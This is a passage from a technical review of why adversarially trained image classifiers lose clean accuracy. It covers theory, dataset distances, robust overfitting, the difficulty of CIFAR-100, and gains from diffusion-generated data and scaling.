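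Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the conflict is unavoidable. Points lie evenly on a line from 0 to 1, and their labels alternate in stripes exactly epsilon wide. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of 50%, which is the lowest robust error possible. Achieving that robust error halves the clean accuracy because points with different labels lie within the attacker's reach of each other.

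### How far apart are images with different labels?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images lie that close together. For every image, they measured the L-infinity distance to the nearest training image with a different label. If two images are more than twice epsilon apart, an attacker cannot turn both into the same picture, so a classifier can in principle get both right under attack.

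The table gives the smallest distances they found, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures in brackets are the same distances in pixel levels out of 255.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Twice epsilon | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8) | 0.062 (16) | 0.212 (54) | 0.220 (56) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8) | 0.062 (16) | 0.094 (24) | 0.110 (28) |
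| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 (1.3) | 0.010 (2.6) | 0.180 (46) | 0.224 (57) |

All the distances exceed twice epsilon, though the margin is much smaller for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. The SVHN figure leaves out three training images, including a duplicate that appears under more than one label. Restricted ImageNet also contains three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Its epsilon is unusually small, but the distances would also be more than enough at the usual 4/255, which requires only 8 levels.

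Restricted ImageNet is also a poor guide to the full dataset because it merges ImageNet classes into a few broad groups such as dog, cat and bird. The dog group alone covers 118 of the original classes, so the measurement does not show how far apart two breeds of dog are, and telling breeds apart is where ImageNet is hardest. Yang and colleagues did not measure CIFAR-100 or GTSRB either. *OCCAM* (2024) extends the test to Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but reports only that images from different classes are typically some non-zero distance apart, which is a much weaker finding than a gap of twice epsilon.

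Yang and colleagues used these distances to prove that a perfect classifier exists for separated data. Their classifier measures how far an image is from the closest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. A CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 54 levels from every other. After an attack of 8 levels, it is at most 8 levels from its own class and at least 46 from the others, so the classifier still picks the same class. They concluded that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

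### Why existence is not enough

The perfect classifier needs a complete list of the images in each class, including the test images, but a training set contains only a small part of that list. With training images alone, the method becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new picture the label of the closest training image. A new photograph of a cat can be 56 levels from the nearest dog in the training set and even further from the nearest cat, so the rule mislabels it. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment and treats it as a distinct obstacle that remains even when the classes are separated.

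Separation is also an easy condition to meet. An L-infinity distance of 54 levels means only that at least one of an image's 3,072 values differs by that much, which is true of almost any two photographs. If the CIFAR-10 images had random labels, images with different labels would still be well separated, except for a few near-duplicates. The same proof would then show that a perfect robust classifier exists for the random labels, although nobody could learn from them to predict the label of a new image.

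The data of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two examples with different labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over 30 times the required distance of 0.12. A perfect robust classifier therefore exists for that sample, but the theorem proves that none exists for new examples from the same distribution.

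Yang and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to real images, because it requires an epsilon of at least $2\eta$ and the usual epsilon is far smaller than the separation they measured. But $\eta$ is the average shift of one weak feature, while the separation is the largest difference between two whole images, so a large separation is compatible with a tiny $\eta$. They acknowledge that their measurements cover actual datasets and do not imply perfect accuracy on every image the source could produce.

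Their training experiments are more informative about the cause of the loss. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 had 93.5% robust accuracy on its training images under ten steps of PGD, but only 43.5% on test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on the training images and 83.5% on the test images. The network was thus close to being both robust and accurate on the images it was trained on, and it failed mostly on new ones.

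If poor generalisation causes part of the accuracy loss, improving generalisation should raise both clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.7%. On SVHN, it raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy by about 2 points and its robust accuracy by about 8. But with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout improved only clean accuracy.

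### How correct training examples can increase the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, assume that an accurate and robust classifier exists, because small changes to an image do not affect people's answers. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned this argument. They suggested that networks that beat people on some benchmarks may do so by using faint patterns that people ignore, and would lose accuracy without them. The traffic-sign results fit this view, since the best network is more accurate than people there. Human vision is good evidence that high robust accuracy is possible, but not that a robust classifier can reach the highest clean accuracy.

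Even if a perfect classifier exists, adversarial training on a limited dataset can make predictions on clean inputs worse. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. A small version of their example has three inputs, with true weights (1, 0, 1).

1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), for which the correct answer is 1. Many sets of weights fit it. The usual method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1), which misses the effect of the first input.
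2. Now add an altered example, (1, 1, 0), for which the correct answer is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1).
3. The first weight has improved, from an error of 1 to an error of 0.5. But the second weight was correct at 0 and is now wrong by 0.5.
4. Suppose the second input varies ten times as much as the first in ordinary data, with variances of 10 and 1. The mean squared error was $1 \times 1^2 = 1$ before the new example. It is now $1 \times 0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.75$.

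Both training answers were correct, and the true weights fit them perfectly. The error rose because several sets of weights fit the data, and the preference for small weights led to a bad one. With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit, and the increase in error would disappear.

The evidence that more data has this effect on real images is mixed. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less as the number of labelled images grows. Tsipras and colleagues found, mainly on handwritten digits, that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when images are very scarce and reduces it only as the training set grows. Both patterns could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues in which the loss of clean accuracy first grows with more data and then falls to zero,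 provided the attacks are too weak to change the true answer.

Raghunathan and colleagues also studied a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network trains on these and the original images with both a clean and an adversarial loss. For linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that this method never increases the clean error and that the robust error is equally low.

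On CIFAR-10 the method reduced the loss without removing it. They used 500,000 unlabelled images, a WideResNet-28-10 and an epsilon of 8/255, and tested with PGD:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
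| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The last two rows are best compared with ordinary self-training, which used the same unlabelled images. By that comparison, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 without the extra images, and TRADES lowers it by 6.7 points, compared with 11.2. Robust accuracy also rose for both methods, so at least part of the original loss in accuracy was avoidable.

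### A different definition of robust error

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the problem to the goal of adversarial training. For example, a blurred picture might be a cat with a probability of 60% and a dog with 40%, and a slight change might make the true probabilities 55% and 45%. The usual training goal still compares the prediction for the changed picture with the original 60% and 40%, so a model that always gave the true probabilities would not have the lowest possible robust error.

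Their alternative, called SCORE, compares the prediction with the true probabilities for the changed picture:

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} D\big(p(y|x),\,q(y|x')\big), \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} D\big(p(y|x'),\,q(y|x')\big).$$

Here $p$ stands for the true probabilities and $q$ for the model's predictions, and $D$ measures the difference between them. With SCORE, the most accurate model is also the most robust.

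SCORE can't be computed for real images because nobody knows how the true probabilities change around a photograph. Pang and colleagues proved that, for a suitable measure $D$, SCORE differs from the usual robust error by at most a constant, the amount by which the true probabilities vary within epsilon. They could therefore keep the usual training procedure and replace only its measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the squared error.

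On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of a small TRADES network from 81.5% to 83.8% and slightly improved its robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million generated images rose from 59.2% to 63.7%, and its robust accuracy from 30.8% to 31.1%. Pang and colleagues also lowered the TRADES weight, which may explain part of the CIFAR-100 gain. Most of the gap in clean accuracy between these networks and undefended ones remained.

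The new definition does not make the test easier. Robust accuracy depends only on the top label, and Pang and colleagues accept the usual assumption that the true label stays the same within epsilon. They also say that robustness and accuracy still conflict in practice when training data is limited.

Training losses have another theoretical weakness. The number of mistakes changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so training has to minimise a smoother substitute. In ordinary classification, many convex substitutes guarantee that a nearly minimal loss means a nearly minimal error rate. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, proves that for two-class problems and most common families of classifier, convex losses have no useful guarantee of this kind under attack. A network could therefore have a very low adversarial training loss and still be far from the best achievable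 robust accuracy. Zhong also proposes smoother losses that have such a guarantee, and reports that they gave higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES in every setting tested.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

Tsipras and colleagues' argument depends on weak features that are useful on clean images but easy to reverse. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, provide good evidence that CIFAR-10 contains such features. Repeating an earlier experiment, they slightly altered each training image so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled the image with that class. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, so the small changes must have carried real information about the classes.

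They also tested how often attacks use such features. For each network, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights. A real feature of the data should influence all the copies, while an accidental flaw should affect only one. At an epsilon of 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network had little effect on the copies. At 8/255, only 0.2% did, so nearly all the attacks altered something the copies also used. Networks with the same design may also share flaws, so this method probably overstates the role of features somewhat.

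By contrast, 37% of the successful attacks on an adversarially trained network at 8/255 had little effect on its copies. Those failures seem to result from chance in a single training run, so a better method might remove them without losing any useful feature.

| Result | Main assumption | Do real images meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | The highest clean accuracy requires weak features that an attacker can reverse | Partly: such features exist in CIFAR-10, but nobody knows how much accuracy is possible without them |
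| Zhang and colleagues, striped example | Examples with different labels lie within the attacker's reach of each other | Not in the datasets measured, apart from a few duplicates and noisy images |
| Yang and colleagues | The distances between collected images also hold for all possible images | Unknown, and a finite sample cannot establish it |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | A perfect robust predictor exists, and attacks never change the correct answer | Roughly: at 8/255 about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their label |
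| Pang and colleagues | The true class probabilities change noticeably within epsilon | Plausible for ambiguous images, but nobody can measure it directly |

For photographs, the equivalent of $p$ is the accuracy that a classifier could reach with reliable features alone, which is unknown. Human answers on attacked CIFAR-10 images suggest it is about 90% or more at 8/255. Since the best undefended networks reach 99.5%, the unavoidable loss on CIFAR-10 could be between zero and roughly 10 points. No comparable estimate exists for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

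## Why is the loss largest on CIFAR-100?

CIFAR-100 probably loses the most clean accuracy because it has few training images per class and many classes that look alike. Controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 support the idea that too few images contribute to the loss, but the evidence on similar classes is mostly indirect. Robust overfitting, the fall in test robust accuracy as adversarial training continues, has the strongest experimental support, but it barely changes clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Ambiguous or wrong labels may also contribute, but how much is unknown.

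The extra loss appears even with a single small network and a single method. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, give baselines for an 18-layer network with plain adversarial training. It has 85.04% clean and 44.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 59.26% and 21.26% on CIFAR-100. The undefended 18-layer networks that Bunzel uses as references reach 93.02% and 72.92%, so the losses are 8.0 and 13.7 points. (The CIFAR-100 reference is a slight variant of the network.)

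### Few images per class

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that this kind of shortage can matter much more for robust learning than for ordinary learning. In their model, each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and $d$ features:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

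The vector $\theta$ is the mean of the positive class. Its length is $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1. The noise $\sigma$ may be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the averages as weights.

Take 10,000 features, noise of 5 and an epsilon of 0.25.

1. With one training example, each weight is off by about 5, although its true value is only 1 or −1. Over 10,000 features these errors mostly cancel. A new example scores about 10,000 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%.
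2. The attacker moves every feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise has inflated that sum to about 40,700, so the score drops by about 10,200 and robust accuracy is roughly 50%, no better than guessing.
3. With 25 training examples, the typical error in a weight falls from 5 to 1, and the sum of the absolute weights to about 11,700. The attack now lowers the score by only 2,900. The remaining 7,100 is about ten standard deviations from zero, so the attack almost never succeeds.

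The number of examples needed to average out the noise grows with $\sigma^2$, and therefore with $\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy, and that no learning method can do noticeably better than 50% with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. With so few examples, even the best estimate of $\theta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in every feature. The attacker can subtract that estimate from one class and add it to the other, so the learner can't tell them apart.

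An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so by this formula ImageNet needs 7 times as many examples as CIFAR at the same epsilon, or 1.75 times as many at half the epsilon. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same dimension and epsilon, so the formula gives the same requirement for both, but CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class.

Photographs are not Gaussian, and the result depends heavily on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. A classifier can round every attacked feature back to its original value, so one training example is again enough for robustness. A similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

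A larger gap in this theory is that it concerns robust accuracy and does not explain a loss of clean accuracy. In the Gaussian model, more examples improve both, and robustness never reduces clean accuracy. The linear regression example of Raghunathan and colleagues, in which correct training examples increased the clean error, fills this gap by showing that fitting attacked examples can distort predictions on clean ones when data are scarce.

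The experiments support both parts. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took far more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, with more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Raghunathan and colleagues still provide the most direct evidence, because they measured the loss itself and changed only the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, the loss shrank as they added labelled images.

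Neither group tested CIFAR-100, so applying the result there is an extrapolation. The average losses are consistent with it, at about 8 points on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images per class, 9 on ImageNet with about 1,280, and 14 on CIFAR-100 with 500. But this is only a correlation across three datasets that also differ in epsilon, image size and classes. A stronger test is whether adding generated images, which eases the shortage of training data, reduces the loss on CIFAR-100.

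### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks can usually train until they fit every training image without doing worse on new ones, but adversarially trained networks often do worse on new images as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training, and then declined while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. The same happened on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The table compares each network's peak robustness with its average robustness over the last five passes through the training data.

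| Dataset and L-infinity epsilon | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Clean accuracy at best point | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell by 6.7 points while clean accuracy rose by 1.4, so this kind of overfitting cannot explain why defended CIFAR-100 models do badly on clean images. Clean accuracy fell only under the L2 limit, from 62.5% to 60.1%, although Rice and colleagues write that both accuracies deteriorated on CIFAR-100. ImageNet is the only case in the table with a large drop in clean accuracy. Its final figures are very noisy, with a standard deviation of 14 points for clean accuracy, and come from extra training of a network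 that others had already released.

Stopping early also avoids most of the damage. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, tracked robust accuracy on them and kept the best version of the network. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they used the test images to choose the version. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the published robust accuracy of TRADES. Training to the end with penalties on large weights, masking parts of images or blending pairs of images did worse than early stopping.

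More recent results are similar. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-layer network with eight methods on three datasets. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell 4.3 points, from 23.85% at its best point in training to 19.55% at the end, while clean accuracy barely changed (58.48% to 58.53%). Robust accuracy fell by similar amounts on CIFAR-10 (5.0 points) and SVHN (4.4 points).

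Early stopping slightly lowers clean accuracy. Averaged over the eight methods, the most robust version of the network was 1.7 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images than the final version. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 1.5 points. These two differences are too similar to explain an extra loss of about 6 points on CIFAR-100.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced the overfitting to particular images. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss during training, then trained new networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest, with equal numbers from each class. Adversarial training produced no overfitting on the easiest images and the usual decline on random ones. On the hardest images, test robust accuracy stayed close to chance, even with longer training and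 other optimisers. Ordinary training on the hardest images still gave useful test accuracy, so the failure comes from combining hard images with a strong attack.

Liu, Huang and colleagues also proved for a simple linear model that training on harder examples widens the gap between training and test robustness, and that the effect grows with epsilon. But deleting the hard images was not the best remedy, so they must also contain something useful.

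This is strong causal evidence about robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-100 has a larger share of hard images, which is plausible with so few examples of each class, this would help explain the loss there too. But the clean accuracies in the table suggest that fitting hard images mainly harms robustness.

### Many similar classes

CIFAR-100's labels form 20 broad groups of five, which *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists. One group consists of baby, boy, girl, man and woman, and another of maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. CIFAR-10 has only two broad groups, animals and vehicles, and few of its classes are as similar as oak and maple. A normally trained network can tell similar classes apart by fine detail in a 32×32 image. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on detail that an attacker can overwrite, so it then confuses those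 classes on clean images too.

The cleanest test of whether the number of classes matters is in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), which trained nine classifiers on different numbers of handwritten-digit classes and attacked them with the one-step method. Robustness fell as the number of classes rose, both when the total stayed at 10,000 images and when each added class brought all its own images, so having fewer images per class cannot be the whole cause. But the dataset was easy and the attack was weak. The classifiers were also undefended, and their clean accuracy was deliberately kept similar, so the experiment does not estimate how much clean accuracy a defence would lose.

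Training with more detailed labels can also improve robustness. *Feature Averaging* (2024) trained one network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and another on only two groups of five, then merged the first network's ten outputs into the same two groups to compare them. The network trained on ten classes was more robust, and the result was the same for handwritten digits. The two findings are compatible because more labels give a network more information about each image during training, while more possible answers make a test harder to pass under attack. The difficulty of CIFAR-100 therefore comes from having to choose among 100 classes, rather than from training with 100 labels.

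If confusion between similar classes causes the extra loss, the loss should shrink when a prediction only has to fall in the correct broad group. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) provides some support for this, using 20 CIFAR-100 classes from four broad groups. An ordinary 18-layer network put 90.93% of images in the correct group, and an adversarially trained one put 87.94% there, a loss of only 3 points. But the training epsilon was 2/255, a quarter of the usual value, and a smaller epsilon would reduce the loss anyway.

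### Do similar classes make some errors unavoidable?

Classes might also be so close that an attacker can turn images from several of them into the same picture, in which case even a perfect classifier would make mistakes. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, calculated how often this happens. They linked any training images of different classes that an allowed change could make identical, then found the lowest possible robust error:

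$$1 - L^* = \max_q\; p^\top q \quad \text{subject to} \quad q \ge 0,\; Bq \le 1.$$

Here $q$ lists the probability of classifying each image correctly under attack, $p$ lists each image's weight in the average, and each row of $B$ marks one set of linked images. The constraint holds because a classifier's probabilities for different answers to one picture cannot add up to more than 1.

Suppose three equally common images come from three different classes. If an attacker can make any two of them identical, but never all three at once, the best classifier gets each image right half the time, an error of 50%. If the attacker can turn all three into the same picture, the probabilities the classifier assigns to the three classes for that picture must add up to 1, and the error rises to 67%. More classes could therefore make the unavoidable error larger.

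This hardly happens on real images. For CIFAR-10 under an L2 limit of 3, six times the usual one, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million sets of three linked images and 10 million sets of four. Including them did not change the lower bound on the error, and links among three or more classes did not change it for CIFAR-100 either. At an L2 limit of 4, only a few pairs of CIFAR-10 classes conflicted strongly. Bird and deer conflicted most, followed by frog paired with either of them. Cats and dogs were not among these pairs, so closeness in pixels poorly predicts which classes look alike to a person.

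Training fell far short of the optimum on a problem with three classes (planes, birds and ships) and 1,000 images of each. At an L2 epsilon for which the optimal error was near zero, TRADES could not get its error much below 60%, when guessing would give 67%. Larger networks helped only at the smallest epsilon. Earlier studies had found a smaller gap with two classes, so Dai and colleagues concluded that current training methods have more difficulty fitting the data when there are more classes, though this inference relies on comparing different studies. The bound also covers only images already collected, a weakness it shares with the perfect classifier of Yang and colleagues.

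The main evidence against the number of classes as the explanation is ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, many of them dog breeds, but a smaller loss. ImageNet's larger images, smaller epsilon and greater number of images per class may offset the effect of the extra classes, so the comparison rules out only the claim that more classes always mean a larger loss.

Results for individual classes cannot show why the loss is largest on CIFAR-100. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) studied six datasets, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and called a class vulnerable if its robustness was below the dataset's average. A vulnerable class may closely resemble other classes, but its images may also be more varied or less typical.

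CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, so CIFAR-100, with ten times as many classes, has a tenth as many images in each. Comparing the two datasets therefore can't separate the effect of having fewer images per class from the effect of having similar classes. Two experiments could separate them, with models trained both with and without attacks in each. Training on CIFAR-10 with only 500 images per class would measure the effect of scarcity without the similar classes. Training on CIFAR-100 with its 20 broad labels would remove most of the similar classes, although it would also raise the number of images per label to 2,500.

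### Ambiguous and wrong labels

Pang and colleagues based their new definition of robust error on the idea that an attack can change an image's true class probabilities. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) further concludes that adversarial training creates label noise even in a perfectly labelled dataset, because the training label stays the same after the attack. Suppose 100 pictures all clearly show beavers, but after an attack the right answer for 10 of them would be "otter". The training set still labels all 100 as beavers, so at least 10 labels are now wrong. The paper proves that, in general, the share of wrong labels is at least as large as the mismatch between the true and assigned label distributions.

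This should affect CIFAR-100 more than CIFAR-10, because a small change is more likely to make a beaver look like an otter than to make a truck look like a frog. But this is a guess, because the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues covered only CIFAR-10. Some original labels are also doubtful. Liu, Huang and colleagues found ambiguous and even mislabelled pictures among the hardest images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

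Two experiments suggest that wrong labels are not the main cause of robust overfitting. *NoiLIn* (2021) deliberately gave training images wrong labels and found that this reduced the overfitting. The best results came when 40% or more of the labels were wrong. A likely reason is that random labels stop the network from becoming too confident about individual images.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) randomly shuffled the labels of only those training images it calls unlearnable. The network still fit the shuffled labels with nearly 100% robust accuracy during training, and its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell almost exactly as it had with the correct labels. The network was evidently memorising these images one by one, and doing so was just as harmful when the labels were right. Memorisation therefore fits the results on hard images better than wrong labels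 do.

Memorisation may affect clean accuracy in another way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes research that divides unusual training images into harmful ones, such as mislabelled pictures, and benign ones, such as a correctly labelled animal in a rare pose. Memorising the benign ones improves clean accuracy, because similar rare pictures appear in the test set, but it does little for robust accuracy. A network that stops training before it has fitted them loses some of that benefit. This loss may be larger on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training images and many variants of a class will appear just once or twice. Networks gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy between their most robust version and the end of training, which is consistent with this explanation, but the nearly equal gain on CIFAR-10 suggests that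 the effect is not much larger on CIFAR-100.

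## How much do more data, larger models and more computation help?

More data, larger models and more computation help a great deal, with diminishing returns. On CIFAR-100, artificially generated training images helped raise one network design's clean accuracy from 61% to 75% and its robust accuracy from 30% to 43%. On ImageNet, a billion-parameter network trained on web images has 71% robust accuracy and higher clean accuracy than the median undefended model. A formula fitted to the trend on CIFAR-10 predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation goes into training.

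### Training images from a generator

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. The diffusion models used for the CIFAR results below learned only from the dataset's own 50,000 training images.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) examined why generated images are useful. It took 10,000 artificial images from each of several sources and checked whether the nearest neighbour of each was a CIFAR-10 training image, a test image or another image from the same source. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, mostly produced near-copies of training images. The nearest neighbour was a training image 84% of the time and a test image 4% of the time. For diffusion images the shares were 22% and 20%, so these images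 are about as close to photographs the network has never seen as to the ones it was trained on.

Images from the diffusion model raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points. Two other kinds of generator produced images that mostly resembled each other, and they raised it by only 1.6 and 1.1 points. A network trained only on a million diffusion images was more robust than one trained only on the 50,000 real photographs.

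On CIFAR-100, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reached 33.49% robust accuracy with a million diffusion-generated images, 3.46 points above the previous best without outside data. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 34.64% robust accuracy and 63.56% clean accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training procedure but used a newer generator. All the networks in the table are WideResNet-70-16s, and an epoch means 50,000 training images, real and generated together.

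| CIFAR-100 training | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0 | 200 | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| Older generator, Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | 800 | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| Newer generator, Wang and colleagues | 1 million | 400 | 70.21% | 38.69% |
| Newer generator, Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 2,000 | 75.22% | 42.67% |

Changing the generator added 6.7 points of clean accuracy and 4.1 points of robust accuracy, with the same number of generated images and half the epochs. The new images were more realistic, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.09 instead of 5.58. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones.

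The labels probably improved too. The older generator made images without a specified class, so their labels had to be guessed afterwards, while the newer one made images of a specified class. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 using the newer generator. Image quality was almost the same, but specifying the class raised clean accuracy from 89.8% to 91.1%. Guessed labels should do more harm on CIFAR-100, where an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 mislabels almost one image in five.

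The last row of the table changes both the amount of data and the length of training, and experiments on CIFAR-10 show that the two work best in combination. With training fixed at 400 epochs, increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 50 million raised robust accuracy only from 63.4% to 64.5%. With 20 million generated images, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised it from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, longer training made the network worse.

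This is because the best CIFAR-100 network was trained on each real image about 400 times over 2,000 epochs, but on each generated image only once or twice. Robust overfitting also disappears with enough generated images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell 9.1 points from its peak by the end of training with real images alone, 5.4 points with 100,000 generated images, and not at all with 500,000.

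These results may also help explain why CIFAR-100 loses more clean accuracy than CIFAR-10. For a WideResNet-28-10, the newer images and longer training cut the loss from 18.3 to 8.2 points on CIFAR-100 and from 8.7 to 3.6 on CIFAR-10. The extra loss on CIFAR-100 therefore fell from 9.7 to 4.6 points, as one would expect if a shortage of images causes much of it. This evidence is inconclusive because the labels also changed and the undefended reference model was trained only on real photographs.

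### Newer results on CIFAR-100

Progress since 2023 has mostly been in clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' large vision transformer is 7.2 points more accurate on clean images than the best WideResNet in the table, but only 1.4 points more robust. Most defended models are still much less accurate than undefended ones. Bunzel found that even the ten most robust models on a leaderboard were 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate than the median undefended model.

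A diffusion model can also help without generating any pictures. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used its internal features, the numbers it computes while removing noise. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(h(x')),\,r(x)\big).$$

$L_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, $h(x')$ is the classifier's features for the attacked image, and $r(x)$ is the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original image. A small network $g$ maps between the two sets of features, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how well they match. Training therefore brings the classifier's features for an attacked image closer to the diffusion model's features for the original. The diffusion model is used only during training.

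On CIFAR-100 with a million generated images, this raised a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy from 68.3% to 69.9% and its robust accuracy from 35.7% to 36.3%, for about 4% more training time. The gains were larger on CIFAR-10 without generated images, where a WideResNet-34-10 went from 84.6% to 89.2% clean and from 55.3% to 57.7% robust accuracy. With 20 million generated images, a WideResNet-28-10 gained less than a point in both clean and robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe the features and the generated images as complementary, but the smaller gains with generated images suggest that the two supply much of the same information.

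### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how far this approach could go on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. They then fitted a formula to the results, which simplifies to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{d}.$$

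Here $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images, $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images and $F$ is their FID. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third remains even with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Poor images increase the second and third terms, so using more of them cannot fully make up for their lower quality.

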